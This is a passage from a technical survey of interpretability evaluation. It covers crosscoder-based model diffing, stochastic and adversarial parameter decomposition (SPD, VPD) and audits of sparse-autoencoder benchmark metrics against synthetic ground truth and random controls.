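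The bias may matter most when fine-tuning changes very little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studies models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing one false fact, and argues that shared features take nearly all the available activations. Its method adds a loss term for the difference between the two models and reserves 80% of the features for that difference. It still ranks features by relative decoder norm, but then tests the top three by steering: adding a feature's decoder vector to the model's activations and observing how the model's answers change.

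When the two models have different architectures, decoder norms are hardly ever exactly zero. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B using BatchTopK and the ratio $\|\mathbf{d}^A\|/(\|\mathbf{d}^A\|+\|\mathbf{d}^B\|)$. The 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average ratio of only 0.888, so a typical one had a Qwen vector about an eighth as long as its Llama vector. That feature would miss the 0.95 cutoff that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues apply to this ratio, but it would score 0.94 on the formula of Minder and colleagues and count as exclusive. The mismatch is easy to overlook because both scales run from 0 to 1 with shared features at 0.5.

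Jiralerspong and Bricken address this problem by reserving some features for each model and forcing the other model's decoder vectors for those features to zero. The norm ratio of a reserved feature is then set in advance, so it is no longer evidence of anything. In a synthetic test, this design found more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model, but usually with more false positives. On the real models, the usual diagnostics were nearly the same for this design and a standard crosscoder. Both explained 81.7% of the variance, and 5.0% and 5.6% of their features were dead.

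Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the two designs by training a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, using it to translate each feature, and steering both models. Reserved features more often had effects that did not carry over to the other model, while many of the standard crosscoder's most extreme features had nearly the same effect in both. Most of the reserved features still didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so they recommend using the method to screen for candidates and then testing each one separately.

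*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) applies the norm ratio without a cutoff. The paper compares a model trained to use software tools with its base model. In a standard crosscoder, it labels the 819 features with the highest ratio as exclusive, to match the number reserved in a partitioned crosscoder. The nearest neighbours of these features are little more likely than chance to carry the same label. But this rule labels 819 features as exclusive whether or not the models differ that much, so the result may reflect the selection rule more than the crosscoder.

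Other changes of method affect what the norms mean in less obvious ways. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network on each token, with an ordinary dense model. The three peaks were not clear, and the paper set its cutoffs at 0.3 and 0.7. With those cutoffs, the formula above can count a feature as exclusive to one model even when its decoder vector in the other is 60% as long. Some features in the shared range had decoder vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions, which comparing lengths can't detect.

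*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) replaces single features with small blocks of dimensions that switch on together. On synthetic data, its crosscoder often put a concept found only in one model in the same block as a concept found only in the other, since each model's decoder could use different dimensions of the block. Such a block would look shared in a comparison of whole-block norms, although neither concept exists in both models.

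## Parameter decomposition: counting components and choosing ablations

SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders rewrite a model's activations, and their encoders determine which features are active. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's weights into components. These components have no encoder and are almost never fully off, so L0, dead counts and reconstruction scores need new definitions. Those definitions depend on how researchers ablate, or remove, the components that don't seem necessary for a given input.

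### Splitting a weight matrix

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $\mathbf{x}$ into $W\mathbf{x}$. Parameter decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple matrices and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term $\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one component, which takes the dot product of the input with $\mathbf{v}_c$ and scales $\mathbf{u}_c$ by the result. The papers use the term "subcomponent" because they sometimes group several into a larger component. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, just as an SAE can have more features than the model has neurons. The remainder $\Delta$, or delta component, is the difference between the matrix and the sum of the other components.

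A component's output, $\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x}$, is zero only when the two vectors are exactly perpendicular, so counting nonzero outputs would count nearly every component on every input. Researchers instead ask whether the model needs the component. They train a second network, the causal importance function, to predict a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each component on each token. An importance of 0 means that removing any part of the component should leave the model's output unchanged, and an importance of 1 means that the model needs all of it. To test the predictions, training multiplies each component by a mask:

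$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0\le r_c\le 1$$

If $g_c=1$, the component keeps its full strength whatever $r_c$ is. If $g_c=0$, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. The loss compares the outputs of the masked and original models and adds a penalty on importance, $\sum_c |g_c|^p$, so that the function assigns a component high importance only when removing it changes the output.

### Random and worst-case ablation

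Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced SPD in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, drawing each $r_c$ at random between 0 and 1. SPD's predecessor kept a fixed number, $k$, of the most influential components on each input. It split one matrix in a toy model into about 100 separate mechanisms, while SPD found 50 components that always acted together as one mechanism. The researchers attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen $k$. With SPD, the number of active components (L0) became a result of training instead of a setting.

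Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, kept the random masks and added a search for the most damaging ones. Their method, VPD, adjusts $r_c$ by gradient ascent to make the masked model's output differ as much as possible from the original model's. The search can also remove any part of the remainder, whose importance is always zero. SPD had been tested mainly on toy models, but the team used VPD to split 24 weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 components.

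The choice of ablation can determine whether a component seems necessary. Suppose one component adds 1 to the model's output, another subtracts 1, and both have an importance of zero.

| Ablation | Size of the change in output |
|---|---|
| Remove both | 0 |
| Multiply each by a random mask | 0.33 on average |
| Remove only one (worst case) | 1 |

If researchers tested only removing both components together, neither would seem important and L0 would be 0. Requiring the output to stay the same under every combination of removals makes both important, so L0 would be 2.

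### L0 above a cutoff

In the 67-million-parameter model, VPD's L0 is 205 components per token across all 24 matrices. This figure counts every component with an importance above zero, but the VPD paper uses other cutoffs for other purposes. If the nonzero importances on one token were 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.004, L0 would count all six components.

| Cutoff | L0 in this example | Where the VPD paper uses the cutoff |
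|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Reported L0 |
| 0.01 | 5 | Grouping components |
| 0.1 | 3 | Labelling components and testing their interpretability |
| 0.5 | 2 | One of the reconstruction tests |

A cutoff of 0.1 has good support. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only components with importances above a cutoff, raising the cutoff from 0 to 0.1 increased the language model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. It also greatly improved scores on a test in which another language model has to spot the one text that doesn't activate a component. An L0 of 205 therefore probably includes many importances that matter little.

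The importance penalty is hard to compare over time because VPD lowers the exponent $p$ from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty at the start and 0.40 at the end, so the logged value can rise fortyfold while the importances stay the same. L0 starts high and falls throughout the run, so the team advises using the importance penalty early on as a better predictor of the final L0. This makes sense for comparing runs at the same step, but not for comparing two points in one run.

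The batch size also affects L0. VPD has an extra penalty on components that are important on many tokens, and this penalty includes the logarithm of a component's total importance over the batch. For a component with an importance of 1 on 1% of tokens, doubling the batch from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens raises the combined penalty per token by about 10%. A larger batch should therefore lower L0 somewhat, even if the data and the loss coefficients stay the same.

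Rescaling can affect L0 too. Doubling $\mathbf{v}_c$ and halving $\mathbf{u}_c$ leaves the component unchanged, but SPD's importance function takes $\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x}$ as its input, so its prediction can change unless the function's weights are also rescaled. VPD avoids this because its importance function takes only the original model's activations as input.

### Dead components and the network that judges them

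A dead SAE feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, whereas a dead component still produces an output in the original model but the importance function never rates it as important. In VPD, that function is a transformer whose listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. If it rates a useful component as unimportant, the component counts as dead, and the only sign of the mistake is a worse reconstruction when the mask removes it.

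The VPD paper counts a component as alive if its average importance is above one millionth, and 9,972 components meet this threshold. The paper uses average importance rather than how often a component has any importance at all, because tiny, meaningless importances make it hard to choose a cutoff. Average importance usually shows a clear gap between the components in use and the rest.

For an experiment on capacity, however, the paper counts components that activate at least once per million tokens. It finds only about 6,500 to 7,000, although one of the runs is the same main decomposition. Importance can't exceed 1, so a component with an average importance above one in a million must have nonzero importance on more than one token in a million. If the later count covered the same components and included every nonzero importance, it would therefore be at least as large as the earlier one.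 Because it is smaller, it must use a stricter definition of activity or cover fewer matrices.

By the main definition, 74% of VPD's components are dead. The team takes this as a good sign, though in an SAE it would suggest wasted capacity and the need for a revival method. Larger SAEs and transcoders often suffer from feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace one broad feature. When the team varied VPD's capacity from half to four times the original, the number of living components stayed nearly constant, as did sparsity and reconstruction. Transcoders, by contrast, used almost all the features they were given.

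A more direct test of splitting is less convincing. It measured the share of features in a small decomposition that had more than one match in a larger one, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output vectors. The share was 57.0% for a per-layer transcoder and 2.7% for VPD. But VPD components are also less reproducible between runs with different random seeds. The average similarity of the best match was 0.48 for VPD's output vectors and 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. VPD's share might therefore be low simply because many of its components have no match at all in the larger decomposition.

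### The bug behind an apparent case of splitting

The SPD paper reported what looked like feature splitting. In a toy model with 100 input features and 50 neurons, the correct description of the output matrix was a single mechanism made of 50 components. When the importance penalty was too strong, SPD split this mechanism into roughly 100 components, about one for each input feature. Splitting usually appears when researchers give a method more components to use, but here they had raised the penalty instead.

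The VPD team later traced most of the effect to negative importances. A function that is flat below zero has no gradient there, so a component rated unimportant could get stuck. To prevent this, SPD gave the function a slope of 0.01 below zero. A raw score of −5 therefore became an importance of −0.05, and the mask could range from −0.05 to 1. A negative mask value slightly reversed the component instead of removing it. The penalty used a different version of the function that treated negative scores as zero, so it did not penalize negative importances.

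Bushnaq and colleagues had defended this choice in the SPD paper, arguing that reversing a component should be harmless if it doesn't affect the output. The code worked as they intended, but the mathematics was wrong for the purpose. The usual diagnostics would not have revealed the problem either. The paper's plots clipped importances to between 0 and 1, so −0.05 appeared as 0, and an L0 that counts values above zero would count neither.

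VPD keeps the importance at exactly zero for negative scores but still passes back a small gradient when doing so would raise the score. With this change, the splitting largely disappeared. A researcher could catch this kind of error by logging the smallest and largest masks before clipping.

### Many reconstruction scores for one decomposition

The original 67-million-parameter model has a loss of 2.71. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the decomposed model's loss under several kinds of mask, leaving out the remainder each time. For each loss, they also report what share of its training compute the original model had used when it first reached that loss.

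| Masks | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every component | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random, between each importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Keep importances above 0, remove the rest | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Use the importances as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Keep importances above 0.5, remove the rest | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Random masks give a better score than complete removal partly because they remove, on average, only half of an unneeded component's strength.

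For worst-case masks, the result depends on how long the search runs. The paper measures the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and masked models, and reports 67.2 when all weight matrices are set to zero. The last column below uses that value as the baseline for a score similar to loss recovered.

| Search steps | KL divergence | Score against zeroing the matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 98.8% |
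| 40 | 1.35 | 98.0% |
| 80 | 3.84 | 94.3% |
| 160 | 25.3 | 62.4% |
| 320 | 40.2 | 40.2% |

The weights and importances are the same in every row, so a report of good adversarial reconstruction means little unless it includes the number of steps. The step size also matters, and the team advises lowering it as the number of steps increases.

The total training loss is not a useful summary either, because about 24.0 of the final 24.62 came from the penalty on the size of the remainder. Doubling the adversarial reconstruction loss would have raised the total by only about 1%.

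### Six components or 150

The choice of ablation also affects explanations of single predictions. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the components fixed and searched for small sets of them that were enough to predict "her". The table shows the probability of "her" for each set under three kinds of mask.

| Masks used to choose the set | Components | Importances as masks | Random masks | Worst-case masks |
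|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances as masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and worst-case | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six components carry information about gender from "princess" to the next word, and two respond to the verb "lost". Together they predict "her" more confidently than the full model does, because the search rewarded a high probability for the correct word rather than agreement with the model. The six leave out components that support or suppress other predictions, and the worst-case test reveals this omission.

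The contrast between 6 and 150 components exaggerates the effect of the masks, because the search for the smaller set also used a penalty about 11 times as strong. In a similar experiment on closing an angle bracket, the penalties differed by only a factor of two, and the sets still had 14 and 158 components.

### The comparison with transcoders

The VPD paper also compares its method with transcoders by replacing all four of the model's MLP layers at once and measuring the increase in loss. The comparison includes per-layer transcoders, which each reproduce one MLP layer, and cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also write to later layers. VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did at the same level of sparsity, whether sparsity was measured by active components per matrix, active components per MLP layer or total active parameters.

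The transcoders in that comparison were trained to reproduce each layer's activations rather than for the test, while VPD was trained to preserve the model's final output. The team therefore trained new transcoders on the final output, and VPD's overall lead disappeared.

The new results depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations or activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders.

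| Method | Loss increase, original inputs | Loss increase, inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Transcoders matched or beat VPD in the setup they were trained for but did much worse in the other. The team argues that the transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors instead of reproducing what each layer does. That is plausible, but VPD's training also masks random subsets of matrices, so it includes situations similar to both tests. Training transcoders on a mixture of the two setups would show how much of VPD's stability comes from this broader training.

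### Objections to worst-case ablation

The main objection to worst-case ablation is that it can exploit harmless noise. Suppose 100 unneeded components each change a word's score by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. Their effects cancel out when all are present, and random masks typically shift the score by about 0.3. A worst-case search can keep the 50 positive components and remove the 50 negative ones, which shifts the score by 5. Many of these components then count as necessary, although the model makes no real use of them.

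Bushnaq and colleagues agree that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. In evaluation, they use the same values of $r_c$ for every text in a batch when searching for damaging ablations. Noise varies from text to text, so one set of values can't exploit all of it, while a systematic flaw in the decomposition will show up on many texts. This makes the test fairer, but it doesn't settle how many search steps a good decomposition should withstand. They have no fully satisfying answer and suggest considering the ablations that people would actually perform, such as removing components related to biology and checking that the model still works on other subjects. That standard is sensible for editing a model, but meeting it gives less support to claims that the components are the model's true mechanisms.

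Splitting matrices into rank-one pieces may also make the test too strict. If two components belong to one mechanism, a worst-case search can remove one and keep the other, even though nobody would want to separate them. The team doesn't know how much this matters in practice and suggests future methods could group components during training.

Dropping partial ablations would allow meaningless decompositions. For example, a decomposition could have a separate component for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, with an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. With all the other components removed, the reconstruction would be perfect and L0 would be 1, even though the decomposition is just a lookup table. Random masks can also expose this, because they partly switch on the components for other texts, so the example supports partial ablation in general more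 than the worst-case version.

The bracket experiment gives more specific support for the worst-case version. When the team removed a group of attention components from the original model, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model relied on those components. The team then removed the same group from the 158-component explanation. With importances as masks, the probability stayed near 1, which wrongly suggested that the group didn't matter. With worst-case masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the original model's result.

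## Testing the metrics themselves against known answers

The angle-bracket experiment had a correct answer to check against, but most questions about SAE features don't have one. Researchers use proxy scores instead, and have to test separately whether those scores are any good.

A score is repeatable if measuring the same SAE twice gives nearly the same number. It is sensitive if the differences between SAEs are larger than that noise, and valid if SAEs with better features score higher. A score can be repeatable and sensitive without being valid, because it may measure a property unrelated to feature quality. Researchers can test repeatability by running a metric several times on a fixed SAE, and sensitivity by comparing similar SAEs throughout training. To test validity directly, they need data whose true features they know.

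### A synthetic model with 16,384 features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to provide synthetic data with known features on a larger scale than earlier toy models. Its standard version has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. Each activation vector is the sum of the features that fire, each scaled by a random strength, plus a constant offset. On average, 34 features fire at once.

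Several details imitate what researchers believe about language models. Firing rates follow a power law, as word frequencies do. Two thirds of the features are arranged in trees, where a feature can fire only if its parent does, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent never fire together. The features also have weak random correlations. The developers estimate that the feature directions overlap about as much as those of a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 features, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE.

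To score directions, the benchmark pairs each SAE feature with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average over the $m$ pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} \big|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{t}_j)\big|$$

where $\mathbf{t}_j$ is the direction of true feature $j$. The pairing exposes duplicates. Suppose two SAE features have cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 with one true feature, and both have a cosine of 0.1 with another. The average of their best cosines is 0.925, but their MCC is $(0.95+0.1)/2$, or 0.525.

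The F1 score measures whether features fire on the right inputs. If a true feature fires on 100 inputs and its SAE counterpart fires on 120, including 90 of the same inputs, precision is 75%, recall is 90% and F1 is 0.82.

No SAE design came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of features so that each group must reconstruct the input on its own, had the best F1, about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the correct answers reached 0.974, so the activations contain information that the SAEs don't capture. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. When the experimenters packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance but matched the true features less well, because they were using accidental overlaps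 between directions.

### The audit of SAEBench

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses SynthSAEBench to audit SAEBench. Chanin helped develop both. The audit starts from five properties of a good metric. The score should track an SAE's true quality where that is known, rise as the SAE trains, and stay the same when only the random seed changes. The metric should also separate different SAEs by more than its score fluctuates between checkpoints, and rank them the same way when a supposedly minor setting changes.

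The audit covers six benchmarks, including sparse probing and automated interpretation, which appeared in earlier sections. A variant of sparse probing called sae-probes follows *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) and uses 113 datasets instead of 5. RAVEL tests whether editing features can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

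Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as a dataset where every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The test removes the $N$ SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy this recovers. If the biased classifier scores 60%, an unbiased one 90% and the repaired one 75%, SCR is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the $N$ features that matter most to one classifier, then compares that classifier's drop in accuracy with the average drop for classifiers of related classes. If the first drop is 30 points and the second is 5, TPP is 0.25.

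| Test | SAEs |
|---|---|
| Score a fixed SAE with five random seeds | Four published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Follow very different SAEs through training | BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each with k = 50 and k = 100, over 1.5 billion tokens |
| Follow close variants through training | Four Matryoshka variants, three training runs each, over 300 million tokens |
| Compare scores with true features | 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs and seven L0 values |

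### Repeatability

The audit expresses noise as the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation over repeated runs divided by the mean score. These results are for one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features:

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
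| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, success at changing the target fact | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest gap that would show, at 95% confidence, that two SAEs differ when each is scored once. It is 3.93 times the standard deviation, a cautious multiplier because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. If one SAE scored 0.09 on TPP and another 0.16, the gap of 0.07 would be too small to show that they differ.

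The coefficient of variation has the same weakness as a reconstruction score, because it depends on its denominator. The RAVEL and TPP rows have almost equal standard deviations, but their percentages differ eightfold because TPP scores are close to zero. Probing accuracy starts well above zero. If guessing gives 0.5, the noise in sae-probes is about 0.7% of the score above chance, which is still very little but more than three times the published percentage.

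### Scores that fall during training

TPP fell during training in all four of the very different SAEs whenever $N$ was 50 or more. At its usual setting of $N=10$, it rose in all four, so the problem at that setting is noise (a coefficient of variation of 39%), not the trend. SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs even at its usual $N=10$, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

Chanin assumes that more training makes a better SAE, and so treats these declines as faults in the metrics. That assumption could be wrong here, because the SAEs had a $k$ of 50 or 100, well below the L0 that *Sparse but Wrong* recommends for the same Gemma layer. Some of the decline might therefore reflect SAEs that got worse. But the same SAEs improved steadily on probing and automated interpretation, and the synthetic tests give independent reasons to distrust SCR.

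### Seven metrics out of 34

Researchers often need to choose between small variations of one design, so the close variants are the more practical test of sensitivity. They differ only in how many nested groups, from one to four, training samples at each step in addition to the full SAE. For each metric, Chanin divided the variation in scores into differences between variants, between training runs of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run:

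$$\text{share due to variant} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}}+V_{\text{run}}+V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics exceeded it.

| Metric | Share due to variant |
|---|---|
| Share of features that are alive | 0.78 |
| Cosine similarity of input and reconstruction | 0.40 |
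| Explained variance | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | 0.39 |
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.27 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.25 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.25 |

Three of the seven metrics measure reconstruction in different ways, and the top one is the dead-feature count in reverse. SCR at $N=10$ had a share of 0.09, and ordinary sparse probing with one feature had 0.05.

The audit also reports that nine of the 34 metrics favoured a different variant in each of the three sets of runs. This is weak evidence against the metrics, because choosing at random among the four variants would give the same result for about 13 of them (38%). The metrics' poor agreement with each other is a stronger sign of trouble. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 on the very different SAEs and 0.08 on the close variants.

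### Validity on synthetic SAEs

For the synthetic test, Chanin rebuilt sparse probing, SCR and TPP with true features in place of concepts such as professions. A valid metric should rank the 35 SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC or F1 do. The table gives rank correlations with MCC.

| Metric | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, the 4,096 most frequent features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
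| TPP, rarer features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The rarer features are a negative control, a case where a sound metric should show no effect. An SAE with 4,096 features is too small to represent them, so TPP scores on those features should not correlate with the SAE's quality, but they correlate with it more strongly than scores on the frequent features do. The best $N$ for TPP also depends on the test. At $N=500$, TPP correlates fairly well with MCC but falls during training, while at $N=10$ it rises during training but does not correlate with MCC.

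In the clearest failure of validity, SCR at $N=10$ ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin constructed from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is possibly because the perfect SAE stores the unwanted concept in only one or two features, so removing ten also deletes eight or nine unrelated ones. An SAE that spreads the concept over ten features would lose less.

Sparse probing did better, with a correlation of 0.87 on tasks that combined two or three frequent features. But it was not very sensitive. When the classifier could use 16 SAE features to detect a single true feature, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

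Even these results support sae-probes only indirectly, because its 113 datasets consist of real text. The synthetic test could not cover automated interpretation or RAVEL, which also need real text.

### The steadiest metric

Mean squared error was the steadiest metric in the audit. Its spread across the very different SAEs was 14 times its fluctuation between checkpoints, compared with 5 to 7 times for sae-probes. It also ranked the four close variants in the same order in every set of runs. But a low error does not show that the features are right.

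Among the close variants, the one with a single sampled group always had the lowest squared error, and the one with two always had the highest sae-probes score using five features. Each additional group has to reconstruct the input on its own, which competes with the full reconstruction, so we would expect the single-group variant to have the lowest error whether or not its features were better. Squared error is probably steady partly because training minimises it directly.

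A separate synthetic test shows that an SAE's reconstruction is a poor guide to how many true features it has recovered. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on data with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When some features fired much more often than others, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, and nearly all of those were among the most frequent.

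Squared error can still be a useful guide to features. Korznikov and colleagues also trained eight SAEs on SynthSAEBench. Ranking them by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by feature recovery, except that one neighbouring pair is swapped. Matryoshka SAEs came last on both measures, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found they had the best features on the same synthetic model. The training recipes differed, so neither result settles which design is better. Reconstruction seems to be a fair guide among SAEs trained in similar ways, but a poor one when a method change affects how the encoder selects features or what the loss penalises besides reconstruction error.

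### Shuffled decoders and random weights

Negative controls can also test a metric on real activations, because a deliberately damaged SAE should score badly. Chanin damaged a Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. One version kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder vectors, so each feature fired on the same inputs but wrote an unrelated direction. The other had random weights, with a threshold chosen to keep L0 the same.

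| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and automated interpretation use only the encoder's activations, so shuffling the decoder does not change their scores. In ordinary training the encoder and decoder improve together, which is why probing scores can correlate with MCC, a measure of decoder directions. A method change that retrains or replaces only the encoder or only the decoder could remove that correlation.

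The random weights also score surprisingly well on probing. Someone who saw 0.745 without the control might think it came from a weak but meaningful SAE. SCR, which the audit advises against using, detects both kinds of damage clearly. TPP's drop is less convincing because it is only about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the original SAE's score (0.029).

### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues used stronger competitors than a fully random SAE. They trained SAEs in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values, and compared them with fully trained ones. These are their results for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160:

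| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper concludes that such baselines match trained SAEs, but it uses the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. With three runs per SAE, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With so few runs, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence of equality.

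A control is informative only if it disrupts the part of the SAE that the metric uses. Freezing the decoder leaves a trained encoder, so a good probing score is expected. The frozen encoder is the fairer control for probing, and it scored significantly lower. It also did worse on automated interpretation, where about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

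The decoder kept near its random start is less random than it sounds. Each vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction $\mathbf{r}$, which allows

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

for any unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$. Training can therefore give the vector a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any true feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a vector has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough for a good score.

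The RAVEL score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. Twenty of the 30 RAVEL comparisons come from layers where even the fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53. On Llama 3 8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL.

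Even so, a high score on these metrics does not establish that an SAE's features are good. If a mostly random SAE scores 0.66 on probing and a trained one scores 0.72, most of the trained SAE's score is not evidence of learned directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs.

The same approach works for individual features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* compares the effect of altering a chosen feature with the effect of altering matched random ones in a small network that forecasts stock-market volatility.

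### SAEs trained on untrained models

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training and with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In a stricter control, they kept the trained model but gave every occurrence of a word a new random input vector.

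On the largest model, automated interpretation scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the stricter control scored near chance. Explained variance was also often similar for the trained and randomised versions. Loss recovered was meaningless on the randomised models because their predictions were very poor with or without the SAE. For example, if a randomised model had a loss of 10.90 on its own, 10.92 with the SAE and 10.95 under zero ablation, the formula would give 60%, even though the model predicts very poorly in all three cases.

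The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomised ones, so the randomised models' features mostly detected particular words. But entropy can't replace the other metrics, because it was also high in the stricter control, where the features had no consistent meaning.

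The random-network control tests whether a score is evidence that the model learned something, which is a narrower question than whether the SAE describes the activations well. A random network may pass on sparse structure already present in text, in which case an SAE that finds a feature for one word is describing the network correctly. When Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench on random and trained versions of Pythia-1B, the trained model scored significantly higher on most metrics. TPP was the exception, because its classifiers started from much lower accuracy on the random model and their accuracy had less room to fall. Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

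### From synthetic data to language models

SynthSAEBench makes every feature a straight direction, as SAEs assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore regard passing it as a minimum requirement, since a design that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how strongly they overlap and depend on each other. If the synthetic settings are harsher than reality in some respect, a design could fail the test and still work on a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include.

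Success on synthetic data carries over to real models even less reliably. When every true feature in the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK had no such advantage, and its partly random versions were as competitive as those of the other designs.

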